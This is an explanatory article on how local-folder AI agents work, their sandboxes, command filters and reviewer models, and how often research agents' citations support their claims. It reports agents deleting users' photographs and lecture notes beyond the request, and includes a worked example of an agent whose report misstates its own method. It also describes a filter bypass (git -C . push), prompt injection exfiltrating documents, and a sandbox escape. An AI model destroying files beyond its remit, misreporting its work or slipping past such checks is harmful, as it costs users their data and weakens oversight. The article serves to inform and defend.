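# Reliability of AI agents that write files and scripts in a local folder

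## How an agent works in a folder on your computer

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and receiving its result. Some agents run on a person's own computer. The user picks a working folder and types a request. The agent then reads the documents in that folder, writes new ones, and writes and runs small programs, with little supervision. Afterwards the user has to judge the files, and the computer has already run code that no person wrote.

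Programmers were the first to use these agents, through products such as Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists data analysis, scientific computing and everyday computing among the other uses. Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app share one set of permission modes, according to the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions page (*权限*), so the same modes apply to an office worker who asks ChatGPT to work on local files and to a programmer using Codex.

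### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model only produces text, so a second program, called the harness, opens files and runs programs for it. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. If the model's reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request such as one to read a particular file, the harness carries it out on the user's machine and sends back the result. The model then replies with another tool call or a final answer. Codex works this way, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), and a single session can run to hundreds of rounds.

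Commercial harnesses are large, and the makers of Claude Code and Cursor do not publish how theirs work. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a small harness called Ark (Agent Research Kit), built to show the parts. Ark is 1,471 lines of Python in 13 files, and its loop takes up 18 of those lines. The loop starts with an empty memory. In each round, it asks the model for the next tool call. If the call is `finish`, the loop returns the answer and stops. Otherwise, it runs the call on the computer and adds the call and its output to the memory for the next round. After a fixed maximum number of rounds, it stops with an error.

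Ark gives the model five tools: list the files in a folder, read a file, search for text, run the project's tests, and finish. The harness tells the model about these tools in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent with every request. Ark's system prompt grew from 13 lines to 33 as Valente found faults. At one stage the model was proposing changes to files it had never read, so Valente added a line forbidding this, but the model can still disobey it.

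With OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini as its model, Ark solved 8 of 10 small software tasks that Valente had set. Two freely downloadable Qwen models had done poorly during development because they strayed from the required reply format and produced unreliable edits. Ten tasks from the program's own author are weak evidence of how good such agents are in general. But Ark does show that the program around the model can be very simple, and that much then depends on which model it uses.

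### Built-in tools and shell commands

Ark's tools are functions inside the harness, and the only other code Ark can start is the project's own tests. Commercial harnesses have similar built-in tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files, and add a shell tool. A shell command is a line of text that tells the operating system to run a program, such as one that copies or deletes files. The agent can use the shell to convert a PDF, install software, or run a script it has just written. Zhong and colleagues note that some recent designs drop the built-in tools and leave the agent only the shell.

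A built-in tool gives the harness far more information about which files will be used than a shell command does. When the model calls the built-in reading tool, the harness opens the file itself, so it has the exact path beforehand. But the harness passes a shell command to the operating system, which runs the program. The command `python tidy.py`, for example, may run a script that reads or changes every file in the folder, even though the harness has only the text of the command.

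### The limited context

A model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so before each request the harness has to reassemble everything relevant: the system prompt, the user's task, the tool calls so far and their results. This text grows with every round. The context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that one request and its reply can contain together. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message and so use up the context window. To make room, the harness compacts the record by replacing the older part with something shorter. Compacting can lose details as well as the user's own instructions.

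An agent often cannot fit a whole folder of long documents in its context. It has to read a few and summarise them, or write a program that goes through the rest.

### A run with forty PDF files

For example, a town's facilities manager might have a folder of forty PDFs, each an energy audit of one school building, and ask an agent for a report on heating use in the schools, with a chart.

The model's first tool call lists the folder and returns forty file names. Three more calls read three of the audits in full. In each, a table on the second page gives the building's annual heating use in kilowatt-hours and its floor area. The model records this layout and a plan of work in a short file, `notes.md`. These notes may already contain an error, because the model has read only three of the forty audits and the others may be laid out differently.

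Forty audits would fill the context window, so the model writes a script, `extract.py`. The script should open each PDF, find the two numbers, divide heating use by floor area and save the result as a row in a data table, `heating.csv`. The harness runs the script with a shell command, but it fails immediately because the computer lacks a library for reading PDFs. The harness returns the error message to the model as the result of the call. The model's next tool call downloads the library from the internet and installs it, which puts code written by strangers on the manager's computer.

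On its second run, the script fills thirty-six of the table's forty rows. The other four audits are scans with no text for the script to extract, so the model reads the numbers from the page images and types them into the script as constants. All forty rows then look alike, even though the model transcribed four of them by eye.

A second script, `chart.py`, draws the chart, and the model drafts the report, which gives an average of 143 kilowatt-hours per square metre. When the model views the chart, two bars are almost flat. Two of the auditors had stated heating use in megawatt-hours, so `extract.py` produced figures for those schools that were a thousand times too small. The model corrects `extract.py` and runs both scripts again. The table and the chart now both give an average of 150. The draft still gives 143 because the model wrote that sentence directly, so rerunning the scripts did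 not change it, and it will stay wrong unless the model rewrites it.

The model then finishes `report.docx`. It adds a paragraph on why the older schools use more heat, which may rest on the three audits it read in full or on general knowledge from its training. It also adds a sentence stating that a script extracted the figures from all forty audits, which is false for four of them. Researchers use the term "claim-code consistency" for agreement between a report's description of what was done and what the accompanying code does. Here the two disagree, and hardly anyone would notice without opening the script.

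| File | How it came about | Where an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| `notes.md` | The model wrote it as prose | A guess from three audits stands as a fact about forty |
| `extract.py`, `chart.py` | The model wrote them and the harness ran them | The script picks the wrong number or ignores a unit |
| `heating.csv` | The script computed 36 rows and the model transcribed 4 | A misread scan looks the same as a correct figure |
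| `chart.png` | The script drew it from the table | The chart inherits every error in the table and can add a misleading axis |
| `report.docx` | The model wrote it as prose and inserted the chart | An old figure survives, an explanation has no source, or the stated method does not match the code |

Anyone can test the computed files by running the scripts again. The same PDFs will produce the same table, chart and four transcribed values, even if those values are wrong. Rerunning the scripts will therefore expose a figure that has no source, but not one that somebody misread. To check the prose, someone has to compare each sentence with the table, the scripts and the audits. That would take much less time with a provenance record, which lists the data, code and earlier outputs behind each result, but this folder has none unless the user asked for one.

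### Right and safe are separate questions

The problems so far concern whether the report is correct, which is a separate question from whether the run was safe. The library that the agent installed could have copied the manager's passwords to a stranger even if the report had no errors. And the draft would still have contained the figure 143 if the agent had worked on a computer with no network and no other files.

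The remedies are separate too. Checking figures and sources improves the first answer, while the second depends on what the agent's commands can reach. The second also still matters after the session ends, because `extract.py` stays in the folder. If the manager double-clicks it next year, it will run with the manager's own rights, outside the harness and its limits.

### Notes and instruction files

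The notes file is mainly useful after the first session ends. Ark keeps its memory only while it runs, so each run starts from nothing. Valente suggests saving the memory to disk as a natural extension, which would let the agent resume an interrupted task and reuse what it had found. Commercial products already keep several kinds of files on disk: Codex saves session transcripts, agents write notes for themselves, as in the example, and users write instruction files, which the harness adds to the model's context. Claude Code uses an instruction file named `CLAUDE.md`, and Cursor reads `AGENTS.md` from the working folder, according to Docker, whose software can run Cursor in isolation.

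Suppose forty new audits arrive a year later. The agent starts a new session with nothing from the old one in its context, but it can read `notes.md` to learn where the numbers are, that some auditors use megawatt-hours, and that four of the schools send scans. This saves a lot of work. But if the notes also contain the incorrect average of 143, the agent may take it as an established fact and report a rise or fall in heating use that never happened.

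This rereading can happen without a person checking the files first. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation gives the example of a scheduled task in which the agent goes through all its session files from the past day and updates its "skills" (reusable instruction files for particular kinds of work) wherever it has had difficulties. Scheduled tasks run without approval prompts if the organisation's policy allows it. Codex works in a separate copy if the folder is under version control (a system, usually Git, that records every change so that people can undo it), and otherwise works directly on the files. OpenAI advises users to try the prompt by hand first and to review the first few outputs closely.

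The manager might write in the instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`, that the agent must never change the PDFs. Anthropic says such instructions shape what its model tries to do but don't change what the harness permits. To enforce the restriction, the manager has to enter a rule in the permission settings. Because the text an agent reads can influence it, the agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places text in a file, web page or message so that an agent reading it obeys it as an instruction.

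### Three kinds of limit

Zhong and colleagues sort the limits that harnesses impose into policies on built-in tools, filters on shell commands, and sandboxes.

The harness can enforce a policy on built-in tools because it performs the operation itself. It can compare the path with a list, then allow the operation, refuse it, or show a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow the action before it happens. A policy can be as specific as the user likes. OpenCode's *Permissions*, the documentation of an open-source agent, describes a default rule that the agent must ask before it reads files whose names end in `.env`, where programmers commonly keep passwords. But such a policy does not apply to programs that the agent starts through the shell.

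Filters are meant to control the shell commands an agent runs. A filter compares the text of each command with a list of patterns, and a match allows the command, refuses it or triggers a prompt. Zhong and colleagues found 120 default rules in Codex, spread over 4,700 lines of code, and 122 in GitHub Copilot for Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code, spread over 5,600 lines. Filters can miss commands because the same action can be written in many ways. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a rule that refuses commands beginning with `git push` does not stop `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic therefore does not regard such a rule as a security boundary around the program it names, and Microsoft says the same of its own filter in *Manage approvals and permissions*.

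Command filters work particularly poorly for agents that write scripts. The command `python extract.py` is the same whether the script extracts heating figures or empties the folder, so a filter that allows the command also allows anything the model may later write to that file.

A sandbox is an operating-system limit on which files and network addresses a program can reach, and it applies however the command is written. If `extract.py` tries to write outside the permitted folders, the operating system blocks it, and the same limit applies to every program the script starts. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains why the limit has to cover both files and network. An agent that can read the user's keys and reach the internet can send the keys elsewhere, and an agent with a restricted network but no file limits could change system files to gain network access.

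Sandboxes have two drawbacks. They do not protect the files inside them, so an agent allowed to write in the working folder can also overwrite or delete the forty audits there. They also block legitimate work, such as installing a library, so most products either leave the sandbox off until the user turns it on or offer to rerun a failed command outside it. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system inside the real one, makes a stronger sandbox. Anthropic's office assistant, Claude Cowork, runs its code in one.

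The word "sandbox" also covers different things in different products. Claude Code's sandbox confines writing to the working folder but by default lets commands read almost the entire computer. It applies to shell commands and the programs they start, while permission rules govern the built-in file tools. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff and students that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the Codex sandbox as covering both built-in file operations and commands.

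Users can also switch the limits off. In full access mode, the agent's commands run with the user's own rights and no sandbox. Cursor labels this "Run Everything", and Codex has a command-line option for it with the short name `--yolo`. In the ChatGPT desktop app, full access appears in the menu only after the user enables it in the settings. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* reports that OpenAI warns there of a significantly higher risk of data loss and leaks. People turn it on anyway, often because of approval fatigue, which is the tendency to approve permission prompts unread or switch them off after seeing many of them.

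### What the main products allow by default

Most people never change the settings, so the defaults matter more than the options. Zhong and colleagues compared six products as they stood in early 2026. Codex and Cursor ran shell commands in a sandbox unless a command failed there. OpenCode had no sandbox. Claude Code, Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI had sandboxes that the user had to turn on. Only those three asked before their built-in tools wrote to a file.

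Several of those entries are now out of date. Google has replaced Gemini CLI, which stopped serving individual subscribers and free users on 18 June 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). OpenCode used to ask before touching files outside the project, but by default it now lets the agent read and edit them without asking.

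The larger change is that a second model can answer the permission prompt in place of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, this model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic has made auto mode the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code. Cursor made its equivalent, "Auto-review", the recommended default on 29 May 2026, according to its *Run Modes*. Codex and Copilot have similar reviewers, but the user must select them.

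| Product | What happens to a shell command by default | Sandbox by default | Files outside the working folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A second model reviews it, apart from some routine commands | Off | The agent reads them without asking in auto mode |
| Codex, ChatGPT desktop app | It runs inside the sandbox, and the user decides on anything beyond | On, with no network | The agent asks before editing |
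| Cursor | It runs in the sandbox where possible, and otherwise a second model reviews it | On | The agent reads them without asking |
| Copilot in Visual Studio Code | The user decides, except on common read-only commands | Off (preview feature) | The agent asks before writes that the harness detects |
| OpenCode | It runs | None in early 2026 | The agent reads and edits them without asking |
| Antigravity CLI | The setting is "request-review" | Off | Access is off |

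The last row follows the settings screen in Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, a tutorial, and may not match every installation.

Unlike a sandbox, a reviewing model can compare an action with the user's request. Anthropic's classifier is meant to block actions that go beyond the request, which could include deleting files inside the working folder, something a sandbox would allow. Cursor's reviewer can open a script before the agent runs it, which partly solves the problem with `python extract.py`. However, the reviewer is itself a language model, and Cursor's is a small one. Anthropic, Cursor, Microsoft and OpenAI all warn that their reviewers can make mistakes or do not guarantee safety.

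When the second model wrongly approves a command, the possible harm depends on what other limits are in place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the Codex version as changing the reviewer without granting new permissions. The sandbox's limits stay the same, and the second model reviews only requests to go beyond them. In Claude Code, the sandbox is off by default, so a command that the second model wrongly approves runs with the user's permissions. A user who wants both the second model's review and a sandbox has to turn the sandbox on.

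When the manager's script failed because a PDF library was missing, the agent's next command was to download one, and the tools handle that command differently. OpenCode runs it. Claude Code passes it to the second model. Cursor's sandbox allows connections to the main Python package index by default, so the installation runs without approval if it stays within the working folder and goes to the classifier if it writes elsewhere. Copilot asks the manager, and so does Codex, because the command needs the network. Codex would probably have asked sooner in this folder, because OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, and in that mode the agent needs the user's approval to write any file, including its first page of notes.

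## Claude Cowork: an office assistant that runs its code in a virtual machine

Anthropic built Claude Cowork for people who can't tell what a shell command will do before they approve it, whereas most of the products compared so far began as tools for programmers, who usually can. Cowork launched in January 2026 as a research preview for the Mac. The blogger stephenvantran (2026) reports in *Claude Cowork* that Anthropic's engineers had Claude Code write the product in about ten days.

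A Cowork user connects a folder, states a goal in ordinary words and gets back finished files. In *They're Here! Meet Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, Glennon of Syracuse University suggests that staff try it on a chore such as checking a busy Teams channel every Monday for important messages. Cowork can also run on a schedule while the user is away.

### Why office workers get a virtual machine

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Approval fatigue set in within weeks, and users approved about 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). Programmers could have judged the commands by reading them, but most office workers could not. One of Anthropic's examples is `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes all files with names ending in `.tmp` from a folder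 and its subfolders.

Anthropic therefore wanted a limit for Cowork that is always on and doesn't depend on the user's judgement. In the first version, the whole agent, including the harness, ran inside a virtual machine with its own Linux system and files. The only parts of the real computer it could access were the folder that the user had connected and a folder named `.claude`. The user's passwords stayed in the computer's password store.

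No program outside this virtual machine was allowed to let a command run outside it. In Claude Code, by contrast, a process outside the sandbox determines whether the sandbox applies to each command. A persuasive hidden instruction or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command without the sandbox.

Cowork first ran its agent loop inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork did not work at all, and the agent could not help the user find out why. Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside.

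Since that change, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, a session on the user's own computer has had two parts. The harness runs directly on the computer. It handles the conversation, fetches web pages, and reads and writes files in the connected folders, and the application's own rules determine which files it may touch. The Linux virtual machine runs shell commands and any code the model writes. When the virtual machine is down, the agent can still read and edit documents, but its shell commands fail with the message "workspace unavailable".

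If the facilities manager from the earlier example had used this version of Cowork, the harness would have read the first three energy audits and written `notes.md` directly on the manager's computer. The scripts `extract.py` and `chart.py` would have run in the virtual machine, and the agent would have installed the missing PDF library there too, if the network rules allowed the download.

### What the two boundaries protect

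The virtual machine protects the rest of the computer from code that nobody has checked. If the downloaded PDF library were malicious and searched for the manager's passwords, it would not find the computer's password store. Claude Code has run commands that empty the home directory on several users' machines. Inside the virtual machine, such a command could reach only the parts of the real home directory that the user had connected.

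Like the other sandboxes, the virtual machine does not protect the folder that the agent works in. It uses the folder itself, not a copy, so a file that a script deletes there disappears from the user's computer. It also does not confine a script that the user runs from that folder after the session. Anthropic's stated aim is only to keep a Claude that goes wrong from reaching anything outside the folder. How much a user can lose therefore depends mostly on which folder they connect. Connecting a folder with copies of forty audits is much less risky than connecting a whole desktop with years of family documents.

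Cowork can connect a folder in three ways: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The manager could connect the audits read-only and give the agent a second, empty folder for the results. Read-write without deletion would stop a script from deleting the audits but, judging by its name, would still let a script overwrite them.

Anthropic says that moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine only slightly reduced security, because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That is a fair point about scripts, but the built-in file tools now work directly on the computer, and only checks in Anthropic's own software keep them inside the connected folders.

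Such checks are easy to get slightly wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location on the disk. The software has to follow the link before checking the path, or it may approve what looks like a file in the connected folder and then open one somewhere else. In the same article, Anthropic reports that across its products, standard components such as the virtual machine software were dependable, while parts it had built itself had failed. That is a reason to trust the file rules somewhat less than the virtual machine.

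Local MCP servers, which are add-on programs that connect Cowork to other software such as a database, fall outside both boundaries. Anthropic moved these out of the virtual machine as well, and treats them like any other program a user might install. Outsiders have also shown that instructions hidden in a file could make Cowork send documents out through an address the network filter allowed.

Many companies install monitoring software on staff computers to spot suspicious activity, but this software cannot detect what happens inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export a log of events afterwards, though Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

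Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic's own account of its product. The developer Simon Willison, who often complains that sandbox makers document their products poorly, called the May article a "fantastic overview" on his link blog, but he was praising the documentation and did not report testing the sandbox.

### The family photographs

Shortly after the launch, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. It deleted a folder that, he said, held all the photographs she had taken with her camera over fifteen years, including pictures of their children and friends' weddings. Docker puts the number of files at 15,000 to 27,000 and says Davidov had given the agent permission to delete only temporary Office files.

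Davidov posted a screenshot of the agent's admission, which Landymore quotes in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*. According to this message, the agent's script had run `rm -rf` on "what it thought was a separate empty folder" but was in fact the existing `photos` directory. The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. It bypasses the Mac's Trash, so the photographs were not there when Davidov looked.

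If Cowork was working as Anthropic describes, this script ran inside the virtual machine, which kept it away from everything the user had not connected. The script could reach the photographs, presumably because Davidov had connected the desktop he wanted tidied. The restriction to Office files, if he gave it in his request, was an instruction to the model, and neither the virtual machine nor the folder's read-write setting would have enforced it.

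Docker interprets the case differently. It groups the photographs with several home directories that Claude Code deleted, and blames all of these losses on agents that run directly on the user's system with the user's rights. It recommends its own product, which runs agents in small virtual machines. This explanation fits the home directories but not the photographs, because Cowork already ran its commands in a virtual machine. Docker also treats the working folder as expendable because a programmer can usually restore it from a code repository, but people rarely keep family photographs in one.

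Davidov recovered the photographs. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, standard recovery tools failed, and at first he could not find the pictures in iCloud, Apple's online storage, either. Apple's support staff then told him about a feature that restores iCloud files to an earlier point. Docker notes that iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days, so he might have lost the photographs for good if he had noticed the deletion a few weeks later.

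Davidov named Cowork as the product, and the screenshot supports his claim that the agent deleted the folder. The screenshot is weaker evidence of the cause, because the agent's explanation is model-generated text and may be wrong about what the script did. Davidov is the only source for the restriction to temporary Office files and for the contents of the folder. The exact folder he connected and the access he gave are not public. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* accordingly lists the case as something Cowork "allegedly" did.

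### The professor's syllabus

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reported a similar loss. He had asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and gone to lunch. The fullest account, Sina's Chinese news report *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), describes the screenshot he posted. In it, Claude says it accidentally deleted his final fall 2026 syllabus and all the 2023 class notes in the top level of the folder, and has not restored any of them.

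Claude had also failed at the original task. It had found one wrong page reference but could not correct the notes. It asked whether Baude could recover the files through Dropbox, the online storage service, or wanted Claude to try. He recovered all of them through Dropbox.

Nobody has established that this was Cowork, and Claude Code can delete local files too. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* refers only to "Claude". Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, notes that the model and interface used have not been made public, and that the cause could be a misread instruction, a fault in the file tools or permissions that were too broad. Even if Baude did use Cowork, the virtual machine on his computer may not have been involved, because Anthropic had by then moved most new sessions to its own servers.

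So the case is evidence that an agent with write access to a folder can destroy files unrelated to the request, but it is not evidence for or against Cowork's virtual machine. As with the photographs, we have only the user's account of the request and the agent's account of what went wrong.

The agent did report the deletion before Baude noticed it, which matters when a storage service keeps old versions for only a limited time. But users can't count on such a report, because an agent that mistakes a full folder for an empty one may not mention deleting it unless it checks the result afterwards.

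Both men got their files back because online services had kept earlier versions that the agent did not delete. Cross concludes that the backup has to be outside the agent's reach. Synchronising a folder is not enough, because deletions are synchronised too. That may be why Davidov's photographs also seemed to be missing from iCloud.

### The move to the cloud

Cowork now runs on Anthropic's servers by default, a change that Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) dates to July 2026. On the individual Pro and Max plans, only tasks that users started on their own computers before 6 October 2026 still run there, while organisations with existing desktop installations can keep local sessions. Anthropic is gradually merging Cowork with its ordinary chat assistant on the individual plans. Claude decides whether to answer a request quickly or start a task, so a user may set an agent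 to work without choosing to.

In a cloud session, the agent loop and the code run in a temporary sandbox, which Anthropic's servers create for that session and destroy when it ends. If the agent needs a file from the user's computer, it sends a request to the Claude desktop app there. The app allows access only to connected folders and checks each request against the user's permissions. When the app is offline, the agent can't reach the computer.

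| | First local design | Later local design | Cloud session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | In the virtual machine | Directly on the computer | On Anthropic's servers |
| Shell commands and generated code | In the virtual machine | In the virtual machine | On Anthropic's servers |
| Route to the user's files | The connected folder, visible in the virtual machine | The same for code, and the harness's file tools for direct edits | Requests to the desktop app |
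| If a part fails | Nothing works without the virtual machine | File and web tools work without the virtual machine | The session can't reach local files without the desktop app |

The main gain from cloud sessions is that the agent's code no longer runs on the user's computer. By default, the sandbox also can't reach a company's internal network. All its traffic passes through a checkpoint outside the sandbox, which the agent cannot reconfigure, and the access keys it holds expire within hours. Cloud sessions also avoid a weakness that researchers found in 2026, which let an agent leave the local virtual machine and reach files across a Mac. Local sessions remain exposed to it, according to TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*.

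The main drawback of cloud sessions is privacy, because Anthropic's servers process every local file that the agent opens. Local sessions were never fully private, since the model doesn't run on the user's computer and has to receive whatever it reads. But a local script could process a file without sending its contents anywhere. Most of the manager's forty audits could have stayed on the computer, because only `extract.py` opened them. In a cloud session, the script could not read them until they were copied to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says it does not train Claude on business customers' conversations.

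Companies also give up some control. Their monitoring software can't cover cloud sessions, just as it couldn't cover the virtual machine, and add-on programs installed on staff computers don't run in cloud sessions. On the Enterprise plan, the sandbox has no network access by default. This is safer, but an agent could not download a missing PDF library until an administrator changed the setting.

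A cloud session might have saved the Davidovs' photographs. According to Anthropic's description, a script that ran `rm -rf` in the cloud sandbox would delete only what was in the sandbox. To remove the originals, the agent would have to send a separate request to the desktop app. The script on the Davidovs' computer apparently faced no such check. The check offers less protection under some settings, because users can give some actions standing approval and organisations can let their staff work without approving each step. Anthropic does not specify in its overview whether the app's file tools can delete files. But they can write files, so an agent with write access to a syllabus could replace it with a bad version without deleting anything.

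## Checking the citations in agent-written reports

Running an agent in a virtual machine can protect a user's passwords, but it doesn't make the agent's report more accurate. Readers usually start checking a report with its citations, because these point to the evidence. Researchers have mostly studied the citations of "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports with links. An agent working in a local folder can do the same if it has web access, and it can also cite the user's files.

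*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models as research agents. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations led to a page on the right subject. But the page supported the facts in the sentence only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across the systems it audited. The two teams used different methods, so the similar ranges are weak evidence about whether agents improved between the two studies.

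### Existence, links, support and coverage

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) gives an example of a real source that does not support the claim it is cited for. An agent wrote that the UK's competition regulator accepted commitments from Amazon in February 2024 and closed its investigation. It linked to the regulator's own page on the case. The link works, but the timetable on the page gives 3 November as the date the investigation closed.

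A program can test most web links by requesting the page. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether dead links had ever worked by looking them up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a page as real but gone if the archive had a copy and counted the address as invented if it didn't, though the archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may have existed. Across ten older models and agents, 5% to 18% of the addresses were dead, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed.

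Testing whether a source supports a sentence takes more work, because a person or a second language model (a judge) has to compare the two. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked whether 4,863 citations from three models answering biomedical questions existed and supported their claims. Only 0.7% were invented. Of the real ones, 15.9% did not support their claims according to one model judge, and 10.6% according to another. In one case, the agent put a Covid vaccine's efficacy at about 91% and cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right, so a claim can be true even when its citation does not support it. Human authors make similar mistakes. A review of 15 studies, cited in *sciwrite-lint* (2026), put the rate of quotation errors at 14.5%.

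An agent could score perfectly on support by citing a source only for its safest sentence. Researchers therefore also measure coverage, the share of claims that carry a citation. Some combine the two as citation recall, which is the share of the sentences needing a source that cite one that supports them. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured citation recall for three leading open-source research systems on 20 questions in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* Nvidia's AI-Q reached 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%.

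Low recall can have different causes. Nearly all the errors that Hirsch and colleagues traced to MS-Agent's lead agent were citation errors. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the system's internal notes instead of the original documents. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, often cited real sources for invented statistics.

### The scores of 14 models

Onweller and colleagues took 130 questions from two public collections. An agent searched the web and wrote a report for each question. A program then extracted every cited sentence with its link and fetched the linked page. A model judge decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and, separately, whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A citation failed the second test if the page contradicted those facts, did not contain them or left the judge uncertain.

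| Model | Questions that produced a cited report | Links that work | Pages on the right subject | Pages that support the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
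| OSS-120B | 40% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4 did best of the 14 models at providing working links, yet more than half of its citations failed the fact check. A working link is therefore weak evidence that the source supports the text.

All 14 success rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, and several are impossible with 130 questions, so each model probably answered only 30. Models released since then may score higher.

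In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls an agent could make. About 79% of GPT-5.4's citations passed the fact check with at most 2 calls, 46% with 10 calls, and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80% to 58%. The researchers think the models confuse facts when they have to combine many sources. Reports based on more searching may also contain more detailed claims, which are easier to get wrong.

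Two scoring rules probably made the results look worse. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences, including any the agent had not meant it to cover. The judge also scored each link separately, so a sentence that drew one fact from each of two pages could fail twice.

### How far the scorers agree

The percentages also depend on how strict the judge is. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of their judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often people agreed with it.

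A model judge can be much stricter than human readers. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two people read the same 100 claims and judged 78 and 82 of them supported. The model scorer accepted only 32 in its first run, because it was much more likely to rate a claim as only partly supported. If the judge of the 14 models was equally strict, a human reader would have accepted many more of their citations.

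Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two scorers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Hirsch and colleagues had people classify 50 sentences by type of error. Kappa was 0.71 between the people and 0.62 between the labels they settled on and the automated method. Kappa was 0.755 between Jeong's two model judges, but only 0.29 and 0.51 in a preliminary check by people without medical expertise, who found fewer faults than the models did.

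Agreement was higher in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), where each claim came with a word-for-word quotation from its source. Two people and a model judge rated 70 of these claim-quotation pairs, and kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86 for every two raters. Comparing a claim with a short quotation is much easier than searching a whole document for support.

### Fifty citations in one report

Even a low error rate adds up over a long report. Suppose a report has 50 citations, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. On average, 2.5 citations will be wrong (50 × 0.05), and the chance that all 50 are right is about 8% (0.95^50). For a 50% chance that all 50 are right, the agent would need to get each citation right 98.6% of the time.

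| Chance that each citation is right | Basis | Expected errors in 50 | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Assumed | 2.5 | 8% |
| 89.4% | Jeong, second judge | 5.3 | 0.4% |
| 84.1% | Jeong, first judge | 8.0 | 0.02% |
| 76.8% | Claude Opus 4.5 in Onweller and colleagues | 11.6 | 0.0002% |

The two rows from Jeong count partial support as right, so they are generous.

Errors tend to cluster because one mistake can affect several sentences. Research systems often divide the work among several agents, which pass notes to one another. Hirsch and colleagues describe a case in which a search agent invented a claim and later agents repeated it. An agent working alone can also carry an error forward through its notes file. If it misreads the layout of one energy audit, it may misread every audit from the same firm.

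Clustering leaves the expected number of errors at 2.5 but changes how the errors are spread across reports. Suppose the 50 citations come from ten notes, five from each, and each note has a 95% chance of being right. If a note is wrong, all five of its citations are wrong. The chance of a report with no citation errors rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The other 40% of reports contain at least five errors, and about six on average.

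If errors are independent, a reader who checks ten of the 50 citations will find nothing wrong about 60% of the time, even though most such reports contain an error. If errors cluster as in the example, checking one citation from each note will expose every bad note. It therefore makes sense to spread a spot check across different sources and parts of the report, and to check the citations near any that fail.

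Checking every claim and agent action is slow. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators each examined 20 research runs, with about 286 claims and 155 agent actions per run. One pass through the 20 runs took 25 to 50 hours, or about 1.25 to 2.5 hours per run. That allowed only 10 to 20 seconds per item, whereas *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that a difficult scientific claim can take hours to check.

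### What citation checks miss

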